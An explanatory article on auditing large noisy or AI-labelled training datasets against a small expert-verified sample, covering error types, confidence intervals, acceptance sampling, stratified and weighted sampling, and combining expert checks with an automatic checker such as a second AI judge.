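# Auditing large noisy or AI-generated training datasets against a small verified sample

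## What it means to audit a dataset against a verified sample

Auditing a dataset against a verified sample means having trusted people carefully check a small part of it, then using their judgements to draw conclusions about the rest. The datasets are training corpora, the collections of examples from which machine-learning models learn. To build a filter for harmful messages, for example, engineers gather thousands of messages, label each one "harmful" or "harmless", and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. The model learns from the wrong labels as well as the right ones. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that deep neural networks can fit an entire training set whatever share of its labels is corrupt, and that they then do badly on new data. It cites error rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets.

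The labels come from cheap sources. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an untrusted source: a program that scrapes images from the web and can take each image's label from its metadata. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small sums, are another source. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid them a base rate of three cents to sort ten tiny photographs into classes such as cat, ship and truck. Judged against the photographs' established classes, single workers got about 18% of the images wrong, and a majority vote among three workers still got 9.03% wrong.

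AI models now do much of the labelling. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether each of 41,944 AI responses complied with a malicious request. AI models often write the items too. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) assembled 86,759 items to train a harm filter. AI models wrote most of them, and GPT-4 labelled many.

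Checking every label by hand would cancel the labour saved by using noisy or AI-generated labels. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students re-labelled difficult prompts from the corpus of Rao and colleagues. The median judgement took 57 seconds, including writing one sentence on what the user wanted. At that pace, one person would need nearly 1,600 hours, or about forty working weeks, to label 100,000 items once. *DT-Guard* (2026) starts from 1,918,565 raw safety examples, which would take about fifteen years of full-time work. One person could check a sample of 400 items within a working day.

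So researchers check only part of a dataset, and often very little or none of it. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of those that used human annotators, 18% reported an error rate. Where the check covered only a subset, the median subset was 200 items, and nobody gave a statistical reason for the size they chose. Of 293 datasets with automatically produced labels, 16 reported any human validation. Practice has not obviously changed since then. For the safety dataset in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people reviewed 128 items.

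The survey by Klie and colleagues cites TACRED, a dataset for recognising relations expressed in text, as a warning about small samples. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but a later team checked the whole dataset and found 23.9%. Sample size alone can hardly explain the gap, because a random 300 items from a dataset that is 23.9% wrong should contain about 72 errors, and the creators found about 20. Either the 300 items were not a random sample, or the two teams disagreed about what counts as an error.

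### The parties to an audit

The *corpus* is the large dataset under audit, and an *item* is one unit of it: a message with its label, a question with its answer, or a pair of answers with the better one marked. The *labeller* is whatever produced the labels, such as a crowd worker, an AI model or a fixed rule. The *verifier* is the person or process whose judgement counts as correct in the audit, and the *verified sample* is the items the verifier has judged. Other names for the verified sample in papers are gold, clean or trusted data. The *error rate* is the share of corpus items that the verifier would call wrong.

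Under that last definition, the error rate depends on who verifies the labels. Two people checked 1,050 of Gemini's labels in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues. Gemini's labels differed from one person's on 4.6% of the items and from the other's on 7.4%, so the same labels have two error rates. The two people also differed from each other on 7.4% of the items, and one marked 161 items harmful while the other marked 103.

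How items get into the sample matters just as much. Gemini labeled 3.66% of the whole corpus harmful, so a random sample of 1,050 should include about 38 such items, but the checked set includes 163. Whatever the reason, the agreement figures come from a set with a much higher share of harmful responses than the corpus, so they don't apply to the corpus without adjustment. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that a classifier was unsure about, with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, instead of sampling at random. Their students gave 27.5% of these prompts a different label from the original. In an earlier audit of 500 sampled items by Rao and colleagues, human annotators disagreed with GPT-4 about whether the prompt was harmful on only 8%. The two results are compatible, because a sample of hard cases should produce more disagreement. Such a sample is useful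 for studying mistakes, but not for estimating how common they are in the whole dataset.

A *checker* is an imperfect automatic judge, such as a second AI model, that is cheap enough to run on every item. The verifier can check only a few hundred or a few thousand items, so the auditor relies on the checker for the rest, but its error rate is unknown. In *calibration*, the auditor compares the checker's judgements with the verifier's on the verified sample and uses the difference to correct the checker's judgements on the other items. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) does this with an AI's uncertainty scores. Suppose the AI's scores give an average error chance of 5% for some group of items, but experts find that 15% of the AI's labels they check in that group are wrong. The procedure then adds ten percentage points to the scores in that group, including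 those for items no expert has checked.

### Three kinds of error

Two corpora with the same error rate can be wrong in very different ways, and the difference decides which remedies work.

Errors are *uniformly random* when every item has the same chance of a wrong label and every wrong label is equally likely. A crowd worker who clicks without looking at the pictures produces such errors. If these workers mislabeled 18% of the images in a ten-class dataset, each of the nine wrong classes would get 2% of the images of any given class. Wei and colleagues saw a low background level of these errors in their data.

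Their workers also confused particular classes. Trucks and automobiles look alike in a tiny photograph, and workers swapped them at a rate of roughly 25–30%, far more often than any other pair. They also favored "automobile" over "truck". This is *class-dependent error*, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. A single table of probabilities, the error matrix, describes it completely.

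With *item-dependent error*, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the item's content. The prompts that Ferrao and colleagues re-labelled included plain requests and adversarial ones, which disguise a request with a role-play or cover story. Human reviewers changed 18.7% of the adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the plain ones. The original labeller had apparently missed harmful requests more often when they were disguised. These figures are shares of all prompts in each group, so a larger proportion of truly harmful prompts among the adversarial ones could explain some of the gap. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) rules out that explanation in its own data by comparing groups of similar items within one class. On two of its datasets, GPT-5.4-mini, a fairly recent model, still made errors at different rates across such groups, though its labels on two others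 had few errors.

Most of the theory addresses the first two kinds because they are easier to handle, but real labellers' errors seem to be more often of the third kind. Wei and colleagues tested their crowd labels statistically and concluded that the errors depended on the image as well as its class, and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) calls item-dependent error the more realistic model of annotation mistakes.

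Label errors are a bigger practical problem when they are concentrated in one kind of example. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which have no particular direction, from systematic ones, such as those of an AI that does worse on certain styles of writing or certain demographic groups. Either kind can distort conclusions drawn from the labels, even when overall accuracy is high. If 5% of a harm filter's training labels are wrong, the errors are a nuisance when spread evenly over all messages, but when concentrated in disguised requests they would train the filter to let those requests through.

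### Four aims

People who hold a verified sample want different things from it, and a sample that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

The simplest aim of an audit is to estimate the dataset's error rate. The auditor checks a random sample of items and reports the share that are wrong, with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in the sampling. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that many projects only need to decide whether to accept a batch of labels or send it back. The paper applies acceptance sampling to this decision, a method the US military once used to inspect deliveries of equipment. The buyer first sets an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision in either direction. These determine how many items to inspect and how many errors to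 tolerate. Because the procedure only has to produce a yes or no, it can require up to 50% fewer inspections than an estimate with similar guarantees.

Audits tend not to set acceptance limits in advance. In the audit of 500 items by Rao and colleagues, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, 82% for whether the response was harmful, and 95% for whether the response was a refusal. They took this as confirmation that the labels were high quality. A buyer who had required 90% agreement on all three would have rejected the response-harm labels.

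Others want to correct the training, which is possible without knowing which items are wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues use trusted items to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, and adjust the training to compensate. Better labels may improve a model less than the error rate suggests. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same hard prompts, first with the original labels and then with human labels, more than a quarter of which were different. The model's average F1 on held-out tests (a score that combines missed harm and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) rose only from 0.800 to 0.811.

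The remaining aim is to find individual bad items and repair or remove them. Automatic tools do most of the searching. In *DT-Guard*, an AI relabels each example and keeps those whose new label matches the original. The rest go through further rounds of AI voting, and human experts see only the cases in which the votes for a new label are unanimous. This saves expert time, but it leaves in place every mistake that the AI shares with the original labeller. The experts' findings also cannot yield an error rate for the corpus, because they saw only suspect examples. Klie and colleagues make the general point that automatic error detection is good for finding errors but unreliable for counting them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) correctly reports its average error rate of 3.3% as a lower bound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in the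 test sets of ten well-known benchmarks and people reviewed only those labels, so any errors the algorithm missed were not counted.

### A running example

Suppose an AI model has labelled each of the 100,000 messages in a corpus as harmful or harmless, with 22,000 (22%) labelled harmful and 78,000 labelled harmless. This corpus is similar in size and subject to the training set of Rao and colleagues. Experts draw 400 messages at random and decide whether each is harmful. We assume for now that the experts are right and that every message has one correct label. The second assumption is fair for many messages but poor for longer texts.

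| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **AI label: harmful** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **AI label: harmless** | 16 | 304 | 320 |
| **Total** | 76 | 324 | 400 |

The share of messages labelled harmful is slightly lower in this sample than the corpus's 22% because random draws vary. The AI's label is wrong in two of the four cells, which contain 20 harmless messages labelled "harmful" and 16 harmful messages labelled "harmless". That makes 36 errors in 400 items, a raw error rate of 9%.

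The two kinds of error would cause different problems. A filter trained on the 20 would block people who had done nothing wrong, and one trained on the 16 would let harmful messages through. The table also doesn't show what the messages said. If all 16 missed messages were disguised requests, the counts would be the same, and someone would have to read the messages to notice the pattern.

The experts have now judged 0.4% of the corpus. How much do these 400 judgements reveal about the other 99,600 items?

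## Estimating the share of bad items from a random sample

If the experts drew their 400 messages at random, we can estimate from their judgements that between about 6.6% and 12.2% of the labels in the whole corpus are wrong, or 6,600 to 12,200 messages. The percentage range would be almost the same for a corpus of a hundred million messages. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

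If 9% of the labels are wrong, each message drawn at random has a 9% chance of carrying a wrong one, whether the corpus holds 9,000 wrong labels or nine million. The size of the corpus noticeably affects the width of the range only when the sample is a large part of the corpus. In a corpus of 1,000 messages, the same 400 checks would give a range about 22% narrower than in a very large corpus, because only 600 messages would remain unchecked. In the running example, the reduction is 0.2%.

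### The interval and its width

The range of 6.6% to 12.2% is a 95% confidence interval: if many auditors each drew their own random sample and did the same calculation, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate. This one comes from the Wilson method, which keeps every candidate rate p that is compatible with the observed 9%. A rate is compatible if it satisfies

|0.09 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/400)

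The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's error rate and the true one.

The simpler formula in most textbooks calculates the standard error from the observed rate, and here it gives 6.2% to 11.8%. The difference is harmless at 9% but can be serious for cleaner corpora. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so in 94.5% of samples with 591 checks, but in only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, because the extra check moves the upper end of their interval from just above 0.5% to just below it. If the sample has no errors, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the corpus certainly has none. Klie and colleagues prefer an "exact" interval, which errs on the side of being too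 wide and gives about 6.4% to 12.2% for the running example.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many checks, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The times below assume 57 seconds per judgement, as in the re-labelling by Ferrao and colleagues.

| Items checked | Errors found | 95% interval | Checking time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% | 1.6 hours |
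| 400 | 36 | 6.6% to 12.2% | 6.3 hours |
| 1,600 | 144 | 7.7% to 10.5% | 25 hours |
| 6,400 | 576 | 8.3% to 9.7% | 101 hours |

One day of checking is enough to distinguish a dataset with 9% bad items from one with 20%, but distinguishing 9% from 10% takes two and a half weeks. The median check in published datasets covers 200 items. If ten of them are bad, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 9.0%.

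Estimates for part of the corpus rest on fewer checks, so they are less certain. Of the 80 sampled messages that the AI labelled harmful, 20 were harmless, an error rate of 25% with an interval of 16.8% to 35.5%. For the 320 messages labelled harmless, the error rate is 5%, with an interval of 3.1% to 8.0%.

All these intervals account only for sampling error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides a rare comparison of a sample with a full count. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters and invoices. In earlier work, the researchers had checked 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels. Seven volunteers then spent about two years inspecting every page, and the comparable figure for the training pages was 8.97%. The gap is about 0.9 points, and chance could explain only about 0.4. Larson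 and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some inconsistencies become visible only across many documents. Verifiers can change their standard or make mistakes, and a larger sample does not correct for either.

### When the sample contains no errors

Now suppose the experts check 400 messages and find every label correct. The corpus may still contain errors. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

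p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 400 clean items the bound is about 0.75%, so a corpus of 100,000 could still contain some 750 wrong labels.

The same formula gives the number of clean items needed to rule out a given error rate. It takes 299 to rule out 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Ruling out an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many checks, so a small sample is poor at detecting rare or deliberately planted bad items.

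Medical researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, warns readers to ask first how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same warning applies to datasets, because an expert who skims 400 labels and objects to none has given very little evidence that bad labels are rare.

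### Accepting or rejecting a corpus

Requiring all 299 sampled items to be clean protects the buyer of a corpus, but it often rejects a producer's corpus that is within the 1% limit. If 0.5% of the items were bad, half the limit, a sample of 299 would contain at least one bad item 78% of the time. Allowing one bad item makes such rejections less likely, but the sample must then grow to 473 to give the same protection against a corpus that is 1% bad.

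In acceptance sampling, the buyer sets this trade-off in advance by choosing an acceptable and an unacceptable error rate. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a corpus at the acceptable rate, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting one at the unacceptable rate. A plan consists of a sample size and an *acceptance number*, the largest number of errors the sample can contain for the buyer to accept the corpus.

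A buyer might be happy with 1% wrong labels and want to refuse 5%, with a producer's risk of at most 5% and a consumer's risk of at most 10%. Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for the smallest plan that meets these limits. It starts with an acceptance number of 0, which requires 45 items to keep the consumer's risk within 10% but rejects 36% of good corpora. Allowing one error takes 77 items and rejects 18% of them, and allowing two takes 105 items and rejects 9%. Allowing three takes 132 items and lowers the producer's risk to 4.4%, so the search stops. The buyer then checks 132 random items and accepts the corpus if at most three are wrong.

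The plan's behaviour at every true error rate forms its *operating characteristic curve*. Some points on it are:

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 4% | 22% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 0.2% |

The corpus in the running example would almost certainly fail. When the share of bad items is between the two limits, whether a corpus passes depends largely on chance, so a buyer who needs to distinguish 2% from 4% needs a larger sample.

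A consumer's risk of 10% at a 5% error rate means that the test accepts a tenth of corpora with 5% errors. An accepted corpus doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of having fewer than 5% errors, because that chance also depends on how often the supplier delivers bad corpora. If every corpus delivered has 5% errors, the buyer will still accept a tenth of them, and every accepted corpus will have 5% errors.

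Inspectors can often stop before checking the whole sample. In the plan above, they can stop at the fourth error, which comes after about 44 items on average if the true error rate is 9%. Sequential plans go further, with thresholds for accepting or rejecting after each item. Klie and colleagues simulated one on CoNLL 2003, a dataset for finding names in text, in which 6.4% of the sentences contain a known error. With error-rate limits of 1% and 3%, the sequential plan needed about 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. The difference is this large because 6.4% is far above both limits. A corpus with an error rate between the limits requires checking many more items.

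### Strata and clusters

A plain random sample ignores what the auditor already knows about the corpus. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the corpus into groups of known size (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the groups. The AI's own labels provide two strata in the running example, 22,000 messages labelled harmful and 78,000 labelled harmless. With error rates of 25% and 5%, the weighted estimate is

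0.22 × 25% + 0.78 × 5% = 9.4%

This is a little higher than the raw 9%, because the sample happened to contain too few messages labelled harmful.

The auditor can also choose how many checks each group gets. The estimate of the overall rate is most precise when each group's number of checks is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its errors, so groups whose errors vary more get extra checks. Here that means checking about 144 messages labelled harmful and 256 labelled harmless. The margin of error for the whole corpus shrinks only from ±2.8 to ±2.6 points, but the estimate of the error rate among messages labelled harmful becomes noticeably more precise.

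Stratification helps more when error rates differ more between groups. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) replayed audits on datasets whose errors were known and counted the checks needed to estimate the error rate to within ±2 percentage points. They grouped 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya by species label and camera station. Concentrating checks on large, uncertain groups cut the median number needed from 814 to 603. On a cleaned version of CoNLL, the same approach saved only 12 checks out of 293. RVL-CDIP should be a good candidate for stratification, since Larson and Leach found that 1.5% of the labels on résumés and 31.3% of those on letters were wrong.

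Sampling in clusters has the opposite effect, making the estimate less precise than one from the same number of items drawn independently. If an AI wrote ten messages from each prompt, experts might save time by drawing 40 prompts and reading all ten messages from each. But if the AI misunderstood a prompt, it probably mislabelled several of its messages, so the tenth message adds little to the first nine. To account for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per cluster and r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With ten messages per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the 400 messages give about as much information as 108 drawn independently, and the interval widens to roughly 5% to 16%. If the labels from each prompt were always all right or all wrong, the 400 messages would give only as much information as 40.

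The same loss occurs when an auditor checks ten labels from each of 40 crowd workers. Drawing 400 items individually from the whole corpus avoids it, even if the corpus is heavily clustered. But an auditor who wants to predict the quality of the next corpus labeled by similar workers still has to consider how many workers the sample covers.

When annotators mark names in text, their mistakes tend to cluster in the same sentences, so Klie and colleagues sample whole sentences and count a sentence as wrong if any name in it is marked incorrectly.

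### Checking until the result pleases

The intervals and bounds so far assume that the auditor fixed the sample size before looking at the results. Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than 1% of items are bad. She checks 299, finds an error, repairs it, and draws another 299. If 1% of the corpus is bad, each sample has about a 5% chance of containing no bad items, and there is a 22% chance that at least one of five samples will contain none. Reporting only that sample would be misleading, even if she did so in good faith.

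Extending a single sample and rechecking the interval also raises the chance of error. If an auditor recalculates an ordinary 95% interval at five evenly spaced points as the sample grows, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 14%. An auditor who stops at the first interval that looks good enough has a more than 5% chance of stopping at one that misses.

A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each check, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. Lin and colleagues construct theirs from imaginary bets. To test whether the true error rate could be 9%, for example, they imagine two gamblers who start with $1 each. Before each check, one bets that the next item will be wrong and the other bets that it will be right, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 9%. If the rate is 9%, neither can expect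 to gain, and each has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40, however long the audit goes on. The auditor therefore rules out 9% if either gambler reaches $40. She tests other rates in the same way, and those not yet ruled out form the current interval. With two gamblers per rate, the true rate is ruled out in at most 5% of audits, so she can look at the interval after every item and stop whenever she likes.

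Being able to stop at any time can require many more checks. On the Kenyan records, an older confidence sequence needed a median of 4,021 checks to reach ±2 points, while a fixed random sample with the textbook formula needed 1,481. The method of Lin and colleagues needed only 603 because it also learns from the groups. On the cleaned CoNLL data, where the groups helped little, their method needed 281 checks and the fixed sample needed 119. An auditor who knows the budget in advance and can wait until the end to look at the results should probably fix the sample size.

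### Samples that were never random

Experts may have already verified some items, such as 20,000 messages from a single forum, and nobody wants to pay for 400 more. The 20,000 messages won't necessarily give a better estimate than 400 randomly sampled items, because they all come from one forum.

Meng gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, however the sample came about:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

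N is the size of the corpus, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. ρ is the correlation between whether an item is in the sample and whether its label is wrong. Random sampling keeps ρ at about 1/√N, which cancels the N in the formula and leaves the usual σ/√n. If the sample isn't random, ρ can be larger.

Suppose the forum's messages were slightly easier to label, so that 6.1% of their labels are wrong compared with 9.7% elsewhere. The correlation between coming from the forum and being mislabeled is then only about −0.05. Even so, the 20,000 forum messages give an estimate of 6.1% with an apparent margin of ±0.3 points, but the true rate for the corpus is 9%. The estimate from 400 random messages would typically be off by 1.4 points, and its interval would reflect that uncertainty.

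Opinion surveys have failed in this way. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016, and calculated that 2.3 million such answers would give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccine uptake in India with official records. The survey with a median of 25,000 answers was off by an average of 37%, and the designed survey of 2,700 people by 14%.

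Dataset auditors can draw 400 rows at random with one line of code, and unlike pollsters, they don't have to worry about people refusing to take part. But experts may find some items too hard to judge, and leaving those out can bias the result, since hard items are probably wrong more often. Larson and Leach disclose that their reviewers could not settle about 1% of the pages. The error rate is 10.5% without those pages and 11.5% if all of them count as errors.

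Some auditors check that a sample resembles the corpus. *SALUS* (2026) audited a benchmark of 1,534 tasks in which an AI turns a question into a database query. Reviewers found errors in 68 of 200 randomly drawn tasks (34%), and statistical tests showed no significant difference between the sample and the full set in difficulty or choice of database. This check can help catch a mistake in the random draw, but it can't show that a convenience sample is representative, because such a sample may match the corpus on every recorded feature and still differ on an unrecorded one that causes the errors.

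A sample of only suspicious items is even less random, and gives only a lower bound on the share of bad items. Suppose a cleaning tool flags 5,000 of the 100,000 messages, and experts check 400 of those and find 160 wrong labels. That implies about 2,000 wrong labels among the flagged messages, or 2% of the corpus, but the other 95,000 messages could contain no errors or another 7,000.

The auditor can repair this by also drawing from the messages that the tool passed. Say the experts check 200 flagged messages and find 80 wrong, then check 200 unflagged ones and find 15 wrong. Each flagged message in the sample stands for 25 in the corpus (5,000/200), and each unflagged one for 475 (95,000/200). The estimated total is

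80 × 25 + 15 × 475 = 9,125 wrong labels, or 9.1%

The method works for any selection rule, provided that the auditor knows each item's chance of selection and no item's chance is zero.

But favouring suspicious items often gives a poor estimate of the overall rate, even with correct weights. Most of the estimated errors here come from 15 messages, each counted 475 times, and the margin of error is about ±3.5 points, compared with ±2.8 for 400 messages drawn at random. The same weakness appears on a larger scale in the audits replayed by Lin and colleagues, where a rival method picked records in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong. In its median run on the Kenyan data, that method had still not reached a margin of ±2 points after 5,000 checks.

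## Combining the sample with an automatic checker

The AI labelled 22% of the 100,000 messages in the running example harmful, but some of its labels are wrong, so this figure has an unknown bias. The experts found 76 harmful messages in their sample of 400, or 19.0%. Their estimate is unbiased, but because the sample is small, it has a standard error of 1.96 percentage points. Combining the two gives an estimate that is more precise than the experts' and free of the AI's bias.

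*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of items can still be wrong about the average by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The AI in the running example agrees with the experts on 91% of the sample. Its 20 false alarms and 16 misses nearly cancel, so it overstates the share of harmful messages in the sample by only one point. If all 36 errors had been false alarms, agreement would still have been 91%, but the AI would have overstated the share by nine points.

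### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

In the sample, the AI labelled 80 messages harmful and the experts 76, so the AI's share was one point too high. If the same is true of the whole corpus, the true share is 22% − 1% = 21.0%. Counting a harmful label as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the general formula is:

estimate = corpus average of the AI's labels + sample average of (expert label − AI label)

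*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its current name and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The version for simple averages is older, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the AI is. Let C be the AI's average over the corpus and T the true share of harmful messages. Random sampling gives every message the same chance of selection, so the sample average of (expert label − AI label) averages T − C over many possible draws. Adding this correction to C gives an estimate that averages C + (T − C) = T. For example, if the AI called every message harmful, C would be 100%, the correction from the experts' sample would be −81 points, and the estimate would be 19%, the same share the experts found without the AI.

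A bad AI can cost precision, though. The standard error depends on how much the differences between expert and AI labels vary. In the running example, the difference is 0 for 364 messages, +1 for the 16 misses and −1 for the 20 false alarms, which gives a variance of 0.0899. The experts' labels alone have a variance of 0.1539. The standard error therefore falls from 1.96 points to

√(0.0899/400) = 1.50 points

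Without the AI's labels, experts would have to check about 685 random messages to get an equally precise estimate, so using the AI saves them about four and a half hours. If the AI had labelled messages by tossing a coin, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be 3.2 points, much larger than if the experts had ignored the AI's labels.

The proof holds only if the sample is random and the AI has not learned from it. If engineers had used the 400 expert judgements to train the AI or refine its instructions, it would do better on those 400 messages than on the other 99,600, and the measured bias would be too small. An auditor who uses expert judgements to improve a checker therefore needs different ones to measure its bias.

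### Why the standard methods give different answers

Prediction-powered inference is one of several ways to combine the two sources, and they give different answers in the running example. The reason is an accident of sampling. The AI labelled 22% of the corpus harmful but only 20% of the sampled messages, so the experts happened to draw slightly too few of the messages that look harmful, and their 19.0% is probably a little low. Each method adds some multiple, λ, of the missing two points:

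estimate = 19.0% + λ × (22% − 20%)

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent random checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sample alone | 0 | 19.0% | 1.96 points | 400 |
| Weighting by label group | 0.70 | 20.4% | 1.43 points | 755 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 21.0% | 1.50 points | 685 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.37 | 21.7% | 2.00 points | 380 |

*Weighting by label group* is the stratified calculation from the previous section, applied to a new question. The experts called 75% of the messages that the AI labelled harmful harmful, and 5% of those it labelled harmless. The corpus estimate is

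0.22 × 75% + 0.78 × 5% = 20.4%

A message in the first group is 70 percentage points more likely to be harmful than one in the second, so the right adjustment for each missing message is 0.70 harmful messages. Prediction-powered inference adjusts by one full harmful message, which would be correct only if the AI's labels were always right. The statistician Aaron Tenenbein worked out the group-weighted estimate in 1970 for what he called double sampling, in which a cheap, fallible method classifies a large sample and an expensive, accurate one reclassifies part of it.

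Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a doctor knows how many people tested positive and wants to know how many are ill. It uses two properties of the test. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful messages that the AI labels harmful, here 60/76 or 78.9%. *Specificity* is the share of truly harmless ones that it labels harmless, here 304/324 or 93.8%. If the true share of harmful messages is T, the AI should label 0.789T + 0.062(1 − T) of the corpus harmful. Setting this equal to 22% and solving for T gives

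T = (0.22 + 0.938 − 1) / (0.789 + 0.938 − 1) = 21.7%

Dividing by 0.727 magnifies any error in the numerator. As the AI gets worse, the divisor approaches zero and the estimate becomes very unstable. In a large corpus, the corrected estimate is only as precise as the sample alone when the squared correlation between the AI's labels and the experts' is one half. Here it is 0.51, so the AI's labels add almost no precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the AI is perfect.

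Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the verified items are not a random sample of the corpus. Suppose the experts' judgements came from an existing test set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages, and the AI labelled 158 of the harmful messages and 12 of the harmless ones as harmful. Its sensitivity is 79% and its specificity 94%, so Rogan–Gladen corrects the corpus figure from 22% to 21.9%. Prediction-powered inference would instead add 7.5 points and give 29.5%, because the AI labelled 170 of the 400 test messages harmful when 200 were. The AI undercounts harm in the test set only because harmful messages are so common there. However, using Rogan–Gladen this way assumes that the AI makes mistakes at the same rates on the test set and the corpus. If the corpus has more disguised requests, the AI's sensitivity will be lower there and the estimate will be too low.

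### Letting the data decide how much to trust the checker

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) uses the verified sample to choose the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. With a large corpus, the best λ is the covariance of the expert and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels. In the running example this is 0.112/0.16 = 0.70, which gives the same result as weighting by label group. Chen and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent in large samples for yes-or-no labels. If the AI's labels are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is roughly the experts' figure.

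Tuning matters most when the checker raises many false alarms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to label about 60,000 comments from news sites. Haiku labelled 22% toxic, while majorities of crowd workers, whose verdicts the study treats as the truth, labelled 7.5% toxic. Haiku flagged 65% of the truly toxic comments and 19% of the others. At these rates, untuned prediction-powered inference with 400 verified comments would estimate the toxic share only as precisely as about 155 verified comments would without Haiku, because the false alarms add more noise than information. With the best λ, about 0.19, the 400 would be as precise as about 435. Even with tuning, labelling the whole corpus with Haiku saves very little checking if the auditor only wants the overall share of toxic comments.

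Choosing λ from the same small sample that measures the bias can make the interval too narrow. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested this by repeatedly drawing small samples from datasets on galaxies and protein structures. Intervals from the tuned method contained the true value less often than ordinary intervals computed from the verified items alone. *Cross-fitting*, which uses one part of the sample to set λ for another, raised coverage on the protein data to that of the ordinary intervals but made the intervals wider. An auditor with 40 verified items should take this problem into account, though it is probably negligible with 400.

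Many checkers give a score instead of a yes or no, and a single λ may then be too crude. If an AI rates messages from 1 to 5, a 4 may mean almost the same as a 5 but something very different from a 3. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, estimating the true average separately for each rating gave narrower intervals than any single λ when the relationship between the rating and the true value was not a straight line.

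### How much checking a second AI can save

An auditor cannot identify wrong labels from the labels alone, so estimating the error rate requires a separate checker. A second AI can relabel every message in the corpus, and each disagreement with the original label counts as a suspected error. The estimated error rate is the share of suspected errors in the corpus plus the average of (actual error − suspected error) in the verified sample, where each term is 1 if it applies to the message and 0 if not.

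Mistakes that the two AIs share don't bias the estimate, even though they never show up as disagreements. Experts find them in the random sample at their normal frequency, and the correction includes them. But shared mistakes make the second AI less useful, because only the experts can measure them.

With a very large corpus and the best λ, each expert check is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

checks without the AI, where ρ is the correlation between actual and suspected errors. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better. They also prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The AI can then at most double the value of the experts' checks, even if it labels a billion items.

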